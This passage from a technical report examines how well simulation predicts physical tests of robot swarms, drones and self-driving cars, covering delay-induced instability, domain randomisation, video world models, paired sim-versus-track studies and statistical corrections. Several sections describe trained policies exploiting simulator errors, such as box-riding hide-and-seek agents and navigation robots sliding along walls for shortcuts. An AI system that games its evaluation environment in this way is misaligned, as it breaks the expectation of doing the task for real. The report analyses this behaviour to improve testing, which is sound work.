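The equation has no maximum speed, so its swings grow forever, but real robots would eventually reach their top speed or hit one another. The result also depends on where the delay occurs. A robot may receive its own position late if it relies on an external tracking system, and slow computers and motors have a similar effect because they delay the whole response. But if each robot compares the others' old positions with its own current one, the same calculation shows that the group settles at any delay. A simulator therefore needs to reproduce where the delay occurs as well as how long it lasts.

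Designers can often make a group more tolerant of delay by using fewer links. A fully connected group of 20 robots needs a delay below 0.08 seconds. If the same robots form a ring and each responds only to its four nearest neighbours, the limit rises to 0.25 seconds. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that highly connected hubs make a network fragile. They also simulated a formation of vehicles whose controller was comfortably stable when tested on a single vehicle. Giving one vehicle its position relative to one more neighbour made the formation unstable.

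Real drones show similar effects. Vásárhelyi and colleagues measured a typical delay of 0.4 seconds, give or take 0.2, between one quadcopter reading its position and another receiving it. They had tuned each aircraft to respond slowly so that it wouldn't overshoot, but the slow response could make the flock oscillate, which they compare to traffic jams that form for no visible reason. To deal with this, they added the delays, position errors and limited radio range to their simulator, then looked for flocking rules that stayed stable.

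One solution is to make neighbours match speeds, as if friction connected them. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) reports that this damped the oscillations in simulation but slowed the flock. Another is to have the controller predict ahead. The five drones in *Distributed Flocking Control of Aerial Vehicles Based on a Markov Random Field* (2023) took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to respond, but they kept their spacing to within about 3 centimetres of the target after the researchers made the controller predict further ahead.

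For testing, the main remedy is to log when each message leaves and arrives while the full group is operating, then reproduce those delays and losses in the simulator. Engineers should also test longer delays than they measured, because the safety margin may be very small. The limit for 15 robots is only about 5% above the delay in this example.

### Why optimisation makes the gap worse

A simulator can be accurate on average and still overstate the performance of the policy an optimiser selects, because the optimiser favours policies whose scores are inflated by error. Suppose 10,000 policies are equally good, but simulator errors shift each one's score at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will on average be nearly 4 points too high. With 100 policies, it would be about 2.5 points too high, so testing more policies makes the top score less reliable.

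Training in simulation therefore tends to favour policies that benefit from its errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may perform very well only because it exploits inaccurate physics, and that transferring it to a real robot can be dangerous. The box-riding agents in the hide-and-seek experiment are an extreme case.

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to rely on simulator errors that help it. If developers test it in the same simulator, the test reproduces those errors and counts the result as a pass. A search for failures has the opposite bias. It looks for the lowest safety margins, so it tends to find situations that the simulator makes too hard, which produces false alarms. Developers who use one simulator for both training and testing can get both problems. Testing in a separately built simulator helps, as long as the two don't share the same errors.

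Developers can also discourage the behaviour most likely to exploit simulator errors. During training, they often penalise large or sudden changes in a robot's commands, because jerky movement depends heavily on exact timing and contact. Mattson and colleagues similarly recommend setting friction so that a search doesn't find group behaviours that exploit collisions. Aljalbout and colleagues describe another method, which compares simulated moves with real data and gives less credit for those the simulator gets badly wrong.

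It also makes sense to make the simulator most accurate for the behaviour the optimiser is likely to find. Aljalbout and colleagues cite evidence that, for training, a model that is accurate near high-scoring behaviour works better than one that is equally accurate everywhere. The same reasoning suggests that testers should try some of the search's results in physical tests, correct the simulator where it was wrong, and search again. The new search may find another error, so one round of corrections is rarely enough.

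### Domain randomisation in training and testing

Developers don't always know the correct settings for a simulator. With domain randomisation, they vary settings such as friction, mass, lighting, sensor noise and delay across runs.

Developers who train a policy with domain randomization run it in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds, and it has to do well across them. They hope that reality will resemble one of these worlds closely enough. Some versions start with narrow ranges of variation and widen them as the policy improves. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with contributing to some of the most impressive results in robotics, including walking robots, a dexterous robotic hand and a drone that beat human racing champions.

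Training a policy across varied conditions may make it too cautious. Suppose a car trains on roads with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.7 and can't tell which kind it is on. To be safe, it must allow 29 metres to stop from 15 metres a second, even on a dry road where 16 would be enough. Training also takes longer because the policy has more situations to learn. Developers can reduce the caution by training the policy to estimate the conditions as it moves and adapt to them, but it then relies on those estimates being right.

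Testers can also use domain randomisation to check whether a result holds across plausible simulator settings. They leave the system unchanged and repeat a scenario while varying those settings. If two robots block a doorway in 97 out of 100 settings, the deadlock probably doesn't depend on one questionable parameter, and a physical test is worthwhile. If they block it only when friction is between 0.31 and 0.33, testers should first measure the friction of the real floor.

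These percentages are not real-world failure rates, because testers choose the range for each setting, and a range that covers everything plausible usually doesn't reflect how often each value occurs. If half the simulated floors are icy, the results will exaggerate the danger in a warehouse where the floor is icy once a year.

Checking that a pass holds across different simulator settings takes many runs. If a scenario fails in at least 5% of settings, the chance that 59 randomly chosen settings all pass is less than 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. This number of runs doesn't depend on how many parameters vary, which makes the method practical for complicated simulators. But applying it to 10,000 scenarios would take 590,000 runs, and it could still miss failures that need an unusual combination of parameter values. If a failure occurs in 1% of settings, there is about a 55% chance that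 all 59 runs will miss it.

Domain randomisation, like a longer search, can't reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the delay in the example above. Including delay helps only if the range of delays tested is wide enough. A group of 16 becomes unstable when the delay exceeds 0.098 seconds, so varying it between 0 and 0.09 seconds would miss the instability at 0.1 seconds.

If developers train a policy on a range of values and testers use the same range, a pass mainly confirms that the training worked. Testers need to include values and combinations that the policy did not encounter in training.

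### Simple simulators with deliberately worse robots

Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, take the opposite approach to making a simulator ever more realistic. They argue that a detailed simulator takes too long to build for a research swarm, where every change to the robots requires new modelling and checking. They instead make a simple simulator harsher than reality, so that a behaviour which works there will probably also work on real robots. In their notation, E stands for the conditions of a run, and the aim is:

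chance of the behaviour in reality under E ≥ chance of the behaviour in simulation under E

Their method, which they call reality-to-simulation-to-reality, has four steps:

1. Measure how real robots move, sense and process information.
2. Build a simple simulator in which the robots are less capable than these measurements.
3. Explore different settings in simulation and draw a phase diagram of the results.
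4. Use the diagram to choose physical trials. If they fail, improve the simulator or the robots, whichever is easier, and repeat.

Vega and colleagues tried this with milling, in which robots form a rotating ring. Each robot was 15 centimetres across and had one infrared sensor, which detected only whether something was ahead. The robot turned one way if something was there and the other way if not. The researchers measured the speeds and turning rates of five robots and found, for example, that robots told to travel at 25 millimetres a second typically moved at about 22. The sensor detected a robot when none was nearby 5% to 8% of the time, and each robot updated its decision about every 0.13 seconds.

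In the simulator, the researchers exaggerated the differences between robots and reduced the area each could sense. They then varied the speed and turning rate of nine simulated robots. The resulting phase diagram had four regions, in which the robots formed a stable ring, formed a ring but kept colliding, collided and got stuck, or spread out. In the middle of the stable region, the robots moved at 0.15 metres a second and turned at 0.75 radians (about 43 degrees) a second. Nine real robots with these settings formed a ring on the first attempt.

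The nine physical trials apparently include the five matches described in the previous section. In the other four, the real robots formed a ring more easily than the simulated ones, which is the direction of mismatch the method aims for. This is encouraging, but nine trials of one well-known behaviour can't show that mismatches will generally be in that direction, and the researchers acknowledge that they judged the regions of the diagram subjectively.

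They had also considered two other kinds of robot. Air currents and other disturbances affected small airborne robots too strongly for the harsher simulator to produce any useful behaviour, and the sensors on a set of small wheeled robots were too poor. Vega and colleagues say the exercise saved them months of work on robots that could never have worked. That conclusion is too strong, because a simulator designed to be harsher than reality can't show that something is impossible. Four of their trials succeeded where the simulator had predicted failure. The results were still a sensible reason to try better robots first.

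The method is harder to use for safety because it isn't always clear which change makes a simulation harsher. Adding random movement makes it harder for robots to form a neat ring, but it may help two robots escape a deadlock at a doorway by breaking the symmetry between them. Vega and colleagues cite research on bumblebees, which keep their nest at a stable temperature partly because individual bees start warming or cooling it at different temperatures. Differences between robots may likewise prevent a failure. Better information can also make a group perform worse, as with the additional link in the vehicle formation. Testers looking for dangerous behaviour may therefore need to run some simulations with robots less capable than the real ones and others with robots more capable.

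### Learned video world models

A learned video world model replaces much of the hand-built simulator with a neural network. Developers train it on large amounts of video to predict what the camera will see next after an action such as steering left. To test a robot, they give its software a generated image and feed the software's action back to the model, which generates the next images. Developers can therefore run closed-loop tests without writing rules for rain, contact or pedestrians. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which generates surroundings that a user can move through in real time. In February 2026, Waymo announced a driving simulator based on Genie 3 that generates both camera images and lidar readings.

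These models can produce scenes that would be hard to build by hand or dangerous to film, but they introduce errors of their own. Each new image depends partly on earlier generated ones, so small mistakes can accumulate. DeepMind said that Genie 3 could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes and retain details for about one minute. If a robot turns away from a parked van for longer than that, the van may have changed or disappeared by the time the robot turns back. The robot could then fail because of the simulator's error, or avoid a collision that should have happened.

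A world model may also generate what usually happens next instead of what the tested car's action would cause. Most cars in driving videos stop in time. If the car under test brakes too late, the model might move the car ahead out of the way because that makes a more typical video. The result would look convincing but hide the kind of failure testers are looking for.

Measurement is also harder with a video model. A conventional simulator can report the exact distance between a car and a pedestrian, but if a video model outputs only images, testers have to estimate it. They may be able to ask the model for snow, but not for a tyre grip of 0.3 or a message delay of 0.1 seconds, so they can't easily check whether a result holds across plausible settings.

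World models trained on video are particularly weak at simulating groups. DeepMind listed accurate interaction between several independent agents among Genie 3's unsolved problems. Video also doesn't record radio delays or battery voltages. If groups of up to 15 robots settled but a group of 16 oscillated, a model trained only on videos of the smaller groups would be unlikely to reproduce the oscillation.

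For now, world models seem better suited to finding unusual scenes that might confuse a machine's sensors than to establishing how several machines will behave together. Testers can check a world model by giving it the opening images and actions from a real recording, then comparing the video it generates with what happened. They should include recordings of crashes and near misses that the developers kept out of the training data, because a model that reproduces ordinary driving very well can still get these events wrong.

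## Do failures found in simulation recur in physical tests?

Testers can answer this question directly with a paired test, running the same scenario in simulation and physically and comparing the results. Few researchers have published enough paired tests to calculate how often the results agree. Of the 235 driving studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 report how often a system passed, failed or disengaged. Far more studies measure how closely simulated images or vehicle movements resemble real ones.

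Published paired tests suggest that failures found in simulation often recur in physical tests, though far from always, and that some real failures never appear in simulation. The samples are too small to estimate a general rate.

### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size Lincoln car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a test site in California. They also built a digital copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper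 is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this threshold leaves only 0.4 metres in front of the car.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven scenarios and ran them 23 times on the track, using a dummy pedestrian on a motorised platform. Two had failed in simulation. Three had passed, but with settings close to those of failures, so the researchers called them marginally safe. The other two had passed, as had all the scenarios with similar settings. The table shows the closest distance in each run, with unsafe runs in bold.

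| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | **2.23 m** | **2.06 m (collision)**, **2.24 m**, 4.02 m, 6.19 m |
| Failed | **1.91 m** | **2.44 m**, 3.24 m, **1.58 m**, **2.24 m** |
| Marginally safe | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m |
| Marginally safe | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 14.38 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m |
| Marginally safe | 5.85 m | **1.94 m**, 6.36 m, 5.73 m |
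| Safe | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 8.50 m, 7.85 m |
| Safe | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m |

Five of the eight track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. If simulated and track results were unrelated, and each run were independent, they would agree this well less than 1% of the time. Simulation therefore helped the team choose track tests that exposed real problems.

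Eight runs are far too few to establish how often failures recur. Five of the eight were unsafe, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91% for the true rate. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the runs covered only two scenarios from the same cluster of failures. Other simulated failures were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

Only one track run of a scenario that had passed in simulation was unsafe. The closest distance in that run was 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 in simulation, but two more track runs of the same scenario gave 6.36 and 5.73 metres. A team that ran the scenario once might have concluded that the simulator was badly wrong or almost perfect, depending on which run it got. The simulated distance did not indicate a risk, since it was larger than in one of the safe scenarios. A better clue was that scenarios with similar settings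 had failed.

Some of the variation came from the track test itself. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone released the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Better equipment would reduce this variation, but track tests already take a lot of work. About eight people spent half a day setting up this scenario, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

Fremont and colleagues used the car's logs to look for causes of the six unsafe track runs. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. The researchers give no matching diagnosis for the simulated failures. Their study therefore shows that the same scenarios led to unsafe runs in both settings, but not that the causes were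 the same. Engineers who use the simulator to check a repair may therefore fix the simulated failure and leave the real one.

### A small car on an indoor track

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran every test both in simulation and on a physical car, whether or not the car had passed in simulation. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks on a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11-metre track, and on a simulated copy of both. To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images as the car drove, for example by blurring them, adding artificial fog or changing the brightness. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. In total, the car attempted 642 laps, half of them in simulation.

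With the ordinary image changes, the car performed the same in simulation and physically in 58% of the 285 pairs. It did worse physically in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation produced the largest difference. With these changes, the car completed 18 of 45 laps in simulation without leaving the track, but only 7 of 45 physically.

The adversarial attacks produced the opposite pattern. The car failed 32 of the 36 simulated laps, and 22 of those failures recurred physically. The other ten were false alarms, and eight of those occurred with a network that completed every physical lap under attack. Stocco and colleagues think that noise and variation in real images made the attacks less effective.

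The study also measures false confidence directly, which is rare. Of 86 tests that the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 (29%) when they were repeated physically. In 21 of those, it left the track and couldn't get back. This rate won't apply to other systems, because the researchers deliberately made driving difficult and used one small car on one track. But the result shows that a simulator can miss many failures even when its builders have carefully matched the camera, steering and road to the real ones.

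The simulator may not have caused all of these mismatches. The researchers trained a separate network for each setting, using laps driven in that setting, so the simulated and physical cars weren't running quite the same software. They also ran each test only once per setting, so ordinary variation may explain some of the differences. The fog and blur were digital effects even in the physical runs, so the study can't show how well the simulator predicts driving in real fog.

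### Drones that change mode

A small drone typically runs a mission program on top of an autopilot. Each has its own modes, such as flying to a point or landing, and a human pilot can override both. The mission program, autopilot and pilot can each act sensibly alone and still conflict, which is emergent behaviour within a single machine.

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, searched for such clashes in their own group's search-and-rescue drone system. They ran 11,160 simulated flights in Gazebo, varying the commands, their timing and conditions such as wind and GPS noise. They sorted the 77 flights that failed into 11 kinds of failure, but three of these kinds were mistakes in the test oracle, the rule that judged the flights. False alarms can therefore come from the oracle as well as from the simulator.

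In one of the genuine failures, the drone did not respond when a pilot tried to take control during take-off. This happened in every run when the command came within a second, in 65% of runs when it came after one to five seconds, and never when it came later. The command worked only after the autopilot left the mode it uses to begin a take-off. In another failure, the mission program regained control while the drone was landing and sent it towards an old target, which made it fly jerkily.

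The team then tried to reproduce six of the eight genuine failures on a real six-rotor drone, using the same software and changing only the map coordinates. Six failures give only a rough idea of how often simulated failures recur in physical tests. Even if all six recurred, the exact 95% confidence interval for the recurrence rate would be about 54% to 100%.

Chambers and colleagues had good reasons for leaving out the other two failures. One depended on errors in satellite positioning, which they couldn't easily control outdoors, and the other could have led to a crash on landing. But other testers will probably also tend to avoid replaying failures that are dangerous or depend on conditions they can't control, and those may be the ones where a simulator's accuracy matters most.

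Physical flights can also reveal failures that simulation misses. *HIFuzz* (2023), which describes tests of how people and drones interact, reports a bug that troubled developers for several months. It affected about one real take-off in seven but never appeared in the simulator. One physical flight per scenario would usually miss such a bug. A tester would need 20 take-offs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 1 − (6/7)²⁰ is about 0.95.

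*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes Surrealist, a program that reads the log of a real drone flight and adjusts the obstacles in a simulator to recreate it. Surrealist then changes the obstacles to make the flight harder. A good reconstruction shows that the simulator can reproduce a past flight, but the harder versions are new predictions and need their own physical tests.

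To test ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, Khatiri and colleagues adapted the part of Surrealist that generates harder tests. In simulation, one experimental navigation program succeeded in 40.3% of the generated tests and another in 71.2%. The developers found this useful and went on to test five of their own programs in the same way. But the researchers left replicating real tests for later work, so the percentages don't show how often the robot would fail among the same obstacles in a factory.

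### Runs that differ when repeated

A simulated run may not repeat exactly even when testers change nothing. Fremont and colleagues simulated four of their track runs five more times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track. The car's path varied between repeats even though the simulator was deterministic, either because messages between Apollo and the simulator arrived at slightly different times or because Apollo itself behaved differently.

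The paths were compared using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two journeys in position and timing. Two otherwise identical journeys have a distance of 1 if they are a metre apart at one point, or if one runs a second late. The average distance was 5 to 11 between a track run and its simulated copies, and 1.1 to 3.7 among the copies themselves. The reality gap was therefore larger than the variation between simulations, but that variation was too large to ignore.

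Random variation can make even a perfect simulator look unreliable. Suppose a scenario fails with probability p, which is exactly the same in simulation and reality. If testers run it once in each setting, the chance that the results disagree is:

chance of disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If a scenario has a 20% chance of failing in any run, simulated or physical, one simulated run and one physical run will disagree 32% of the time. When testers replay a scenario on the track because it failed once in simulation, it has only a 20% chance of failing again, so they may wrongly dismiss the first failure as a false alarm. They should therefore repeat the scenario many times in simulation before taking it to the track. If it fails in 20% of those runs, they should expect a single physical run to be safe.

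Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the software. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites research that found such tests quite common in simulations of driver-assistance systems. Discarding them would be a mistake when looking for emergent behaviour, because a deadlock or a clash between modes may depend on small differences in timing. Fremont and colleagues suggest that large variation between runs may itself be a sign that the driving software is too sensitive.

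### Failures that appear in several simulators

Changing the simulator can also change the result. Borg and colleagues (2021) ran driver-assistance tests in two simulators and, according to Stocco and colleagues, found low agreement between the results. At least one simulator was therefore wrong in many cases, but the study did not compare either with physical tests, so we cannot tell which.

Sorokin and colleagues had the same lane-keeping system drive along a 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

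They respond to such disagreements by using several simulators together, which they call an ensemble. A program generates roads, runs the driving system on each road in two simulators, and scores each run. It then favours roads where both scores are bad and close together. The researchers call a failure valid if it occurs in all three of their simulators, and assume that such a failure reveals a real defect in the driving system. On average, 70% of the failures from their method were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searched in each simulator separately and then combined the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

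These percentages measure agreement between simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such agreement implies agreement with physical tests. There are two reasons to doubt that it does.

Simulators can share an error. In the small-car study, adversarial attacks worked better on clean simulated images than on noisy real ones. If three simulators produced clean images, they might all show a failure that would not occur with real images, and the filter would keep this false alarm as valid.

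A real failure may also appear in only one simulator. The group of 16 robots in the previous section became unstable only when messages took a tenth of a second to arrive. If only one of three simulators included this delay, the filter would discard the failure because it didn't appear in the two less realistic ones.

Even without such a systematic difference, requiring every simulator to agree can discard many real failures. If three simulators each reproduce 80% of real failures, independently of one another, all three will reproduce only about half of them (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The requirement is much better at removing false alarms, as long as the simulators' errors are independent. If each simulator has a 20% chance of producing a particular false alarm, the chance that all three do is less than 1% (0.2³ = 0.008).

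Engineers can reasonably start by replaying the failures that several simulators produce, but they should not discard the rest just because the simulators disagree. When only one simulator produces a failure, engineers should find out how that simulator differs from the others. The failure justifies a physical test if the difference is a realistic message delay, for example, but not if the simulator lets a robot push itself along without touching the ground.

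### Why teams know more about false alarms than false confidence

Teams mostly choose scenarios that failed in simulation for physical tests, because they want to confirm and fix those failures. This measures false alarms, where a simulated failure does not recur physically, but not false confidence, where a system passes in simulation and fails physically.

In the pedestrian study, about 26 of the 1,294 simulated scenarios failed and about 1,268 passed. If the track results applied to all of them, about 16 of the failures (5 in 8) and about 85 of the passes (1 in 15) would be unsafe on the track. The passes would include about five times as many unsafe scenarios as the failures, even though each pass was much less likely to be unsafe.

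The figure of 85 is only an illustration, because the researchers didn't choose the passes at random. Ten of the 15 runs were of marginally safe scenarios, chosen because they were close to failures. The sample is also very small, so the exact 95% interval for 1 in 15 is wide, at about 0.2% to 32%. That would mean 2 to about 400 dangerous scenarios among the passes.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs that pass in simulation fail in physical tests, a team would have to replay 299 randomly chosen passing runs on the track without a failure. At 10 to 15 minutes each, the replays would take 50 to 75 hours, and few teams will do this for one type of scenario.

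Stocco and colleagues tried to find the doubtful passes with fewer physical tests. They measured each network's uncertainty about its steering in simulation by randomly switching off parts of the network and seeing how much its steering output varied. Physically repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have taken 42 tests instead of 86 and found 21 of the 25 physical failures.

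The method would have found 84% of the failures with half the work, which is a good result, but it needs a trial on other vehicles. Because it selects passes that are unusually likely to fail, their failure rate would overstate the rate among all passes. A team that wants to both find failures and estimate how common they are should use most of its physical tests on doubtful passes and a few on passes chosen at random.

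Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and in physical tests. They also want researchers to separate routine scenarios from borderline ones, which are close to the limit of what is acceptable. Separating them would make studies easier to compare, since a team that replays only borderline scenarios will find more disagreement between simulation and physical tests than one that replays routine scenarios, even with the same simulator.

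### One machine or several

All the paired tests above involved a single machine. The Lincoln met one dummy, which followed a set path and couldn't react to the car. The small car drove alone on an empty track. The drone failures involved interaction only between programs and a pilot controlling one aircraft. These results don't measure how often a simulated failure recurs when it depends on several machines responding to one another.

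The closest evidence is from the robot swarms described earlier, where 27 of 30 simulated controllers produced the expected pattern within three physical attempts. But those patterns were useful ones, and failures may be harder to reproduce. Robots can settle into a stable pattern from many starting positions, whereas a collision may require each machine to be in a particular place at a particular moment.

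A physical test of a group failure is hard to interpret when the failure depends on precise timing. Suppose a crash happens only if three vehicles each arrive within half a second of a planned time, and the test team achieves this for each vehicle 70% of the time. All three will be on time in only about a third of the runs (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If a run ends without a crash, the most likely explanation is that the team didn't reproduce the scenario.

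The team can check this by recording when each vehicle arrived and simulating the run again with those times, as Fremont and colleagues did for the pedestrian. If the new simulation is safe, the physical run hasn't tested the original failure, and the team needs to try again. If the simulated vehicles still crash in nearly every repeat, the team has much better evidence of a false alarm.

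## How much can simulated runs add to a few physical ones?

A team that can run only a few paired tests can use them to measure the simulator's error and then correct a much larger set of simulated results. How much this adds depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, which it can do in some ways but not in others.

### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose a self-driving car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. Testers can compare simulation with reality at four levels:

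- **Sensor signals:** do the simulated camera and lidar produce what the real ones would?
- **Trajectories:** does the car follow the same path at the same speed?
- **Verdicts:** do the same scenarios pass and fail?
- **Rankings:** is the driving system that does better in simulation also better on the road?

Simulated and real runs can agree at one level and disagree at another. If the simulated images are perfect but the simulated brakes are too strong, the sensor signals agree but the trajectories don't. Suppose a test requires the car to stop at least 2 metres from a pedestrian. If the simulated car stops at 2.1 metres and the real one at 1.9, the trajectories agree to within 20 centimetres, but only the simulated run passes. If they stop at 9 metres and 4 metres, both runs pass even though the trajectories disagree badly.

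A simulator can rank two systems correctly while missing most of their failures. Suppose the systems fail in 10% and 20% of real scenarios, but in only 1% and 2% of simulated ones. The simulated results put them in the right order but miss at least nine in ten real failures. A simulator can also get nearly every pass-or-fail verdict right and still rank two systems wrongly. Suppose systems C and D each attempt the same 100 scenarios, and C really fails four times and D twice. If the simulator misses three of C's failures but gets everything else right, 197 of its 200 verdicts are correct. It still ranks C above D, because it shows C failing once and D twice.

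The accuracy a simulation needs depends on the decision it supports. A developer choosing between two versions of a program needs correct rankings, while someone deciding whether a car is safe enough needs correct failure rates. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which decision a simulation supports before judging whether it is accurate enough.

### A simulator setting that robots exploited

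In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether a simulator could rank navigation policies. They used LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles. They loaded a 3D scan of the room into Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition in 2019. Nine policies, all trained in simulation, each attempted the same 15 journeys three times in both the room and the simulator, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 physical runs took about 40 hours.

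The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For the success rate, it was 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

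One cause was a setting that let a simulated robot slide along any wall it hit. Policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, and the scoring program counted each slide as a straight line, even if that line went through the wall. A real LoCoBot stops when its bump sensors touch something. Several other simulators also allow sliding, because it makes movement smoother for human operators.

Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator with and without sliding, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no movement error. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five. One policy that relied on a colour camera had a route score of 0.69 in the original simulator, 0.42 in the adjusted one and 0.44 in reality. Sliding in the original simulator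 had inflated this policy's score even though it had trained without sliding.

Real robots do make movement errors, so the most predictive simulator was less realistic in this respect. The researchers suspect that their model of the errors was wrong. This case supports their argument that people should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts real results. Visual detail still mattered. Removing 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned room reduced the correlation by 23%.

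The improved figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to measure the correlation. With only nine policies, a standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and for 0.18 it runs from about −0.55 to 0.75. The physical explanation, that real robots can't slide along walls, is stronger evidence than the change in the numbers.

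### Scoring the rankings of robot policies

Later studies of robot arms and hands have also found that the simulator's settings matter a great deal. The 2023 study *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* compared results from four tasks on real robots with two sets of simulations. The correlation was −0.475 for a general benchmark, so policies that did better in the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations built to mirror the real tests.

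*WorldComposer* (2026), which generates simulated scenes that resemble real ones, reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. The comparison includes several levels of difficulty, which can make a high correlation easier to achieve. If every policy succeeds 90% of the time in easy scenes and 30% in hard ones, a simulator that reproduces this difference will produce a high correlation even if it doesn't distinguish between policies. *WorldComposer* also reports that the policies' rankings held, which is more useful for choosing between them.

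*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that Pearson correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies, so it treats trivial and serious mistakes alike. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, accounts for how serious each mistake is. For each policy, it finds the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences across policies. A lower value is better. The table compares two invented simulators.

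| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Spearman correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 80% | 78% | 40% | | |
| First simulator | 70% | 75% | 30% | 0.5 | 1.3 points |
| Second simulator | 75% | 30% | 40% | 0.5 | 25.3 points |

The first simulator swaps A and B, which hardly matters because they are almost equally good. The second swaps B and C, and a team that relied on it could choose a policy that succeeds half as often.

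Researchers have also begun to evaluate robot policies in the learned video models described earlier. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) leaves it to future work to measure how well paired results from these models agree with reality. Good rankings alone wouldn't show that they agree, since a video model that makes every grip a little too secure might rank policies correctly and still overstate how often each one succeeds.

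### Correcting simulation with paired tests

To estimate a real failure rate, a team can start with the simulated rate and add a correction from paired tests. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the estimate is:

estimated failure rate = simulated failure rate over N runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over n pairs

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Suppose a car fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs, and the team also runs 100 paired tests with these results:

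| | Fails physically | Passes physically |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 3 | 1 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 3 | 93 |

Three scenarios fail only in reality and one fails only in simulation, so the correction is (3 − 1)/100, or 2 percentage points. The estimated failure rate is 4% + 2% = 6%.

The physical runs alone would give the same answer, since six of the 100 failed. The benefit is in precision. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the truth, has one part from the simulated runs and one from the pairs:

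standard error = √[0.04 × 0.96/10,000 + (0.04 − 0.02²)/100] ≈ 2.0 percentage points

The second 0.04 is the fraction of pairs that disagree. With the physical runs alone, the standard error would be √(0.06 × 0.94/100), or about 2.4 points. Reducing it to 2.0 would take about 141 physical runs, so the 10,000 simulated runs reduce the error as much as about 41 extra physical ones would. An unlimited number of simulated runs would match only about 42, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs.

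The simulated runs help by showing whether the scenarios on the track were unusually hard. Suppose five scenarios had failed in both settings instead of three. The physical failure rate would be 8%, but the system would also have failed 6% of those scenarios in simulation, compared with 4% of scenarios in general. The estimate would still be 6%, because the method subtracts that two-point difference as the effect of an unlucky selection.

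This works only if the pairs are a random sample of the same kinds of scenario as the simulated runs. Most of the published paired tests in the previous section don't qualify, because the researchers picked scenarios that had failed or nearly failed in simulation. A team can still choose some scenarios more often than others if it knows the probability of choosing each one and weights the results accordingly.

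### How correlation limits the benefit

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, improve the estimate by multiplying the simulated results by a weight, β:

estimate = β × simulated failure rate over N runs + average of (real result − β × simulated result) over n pairs

If the simulated results are useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the physical runs. Without a weight, useless results would make the estimate less precise than the physical runs alone. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.71, which reduces the standard error to 1.9 points and makes the simulated runs equivalent to about 53 extra physical ones.

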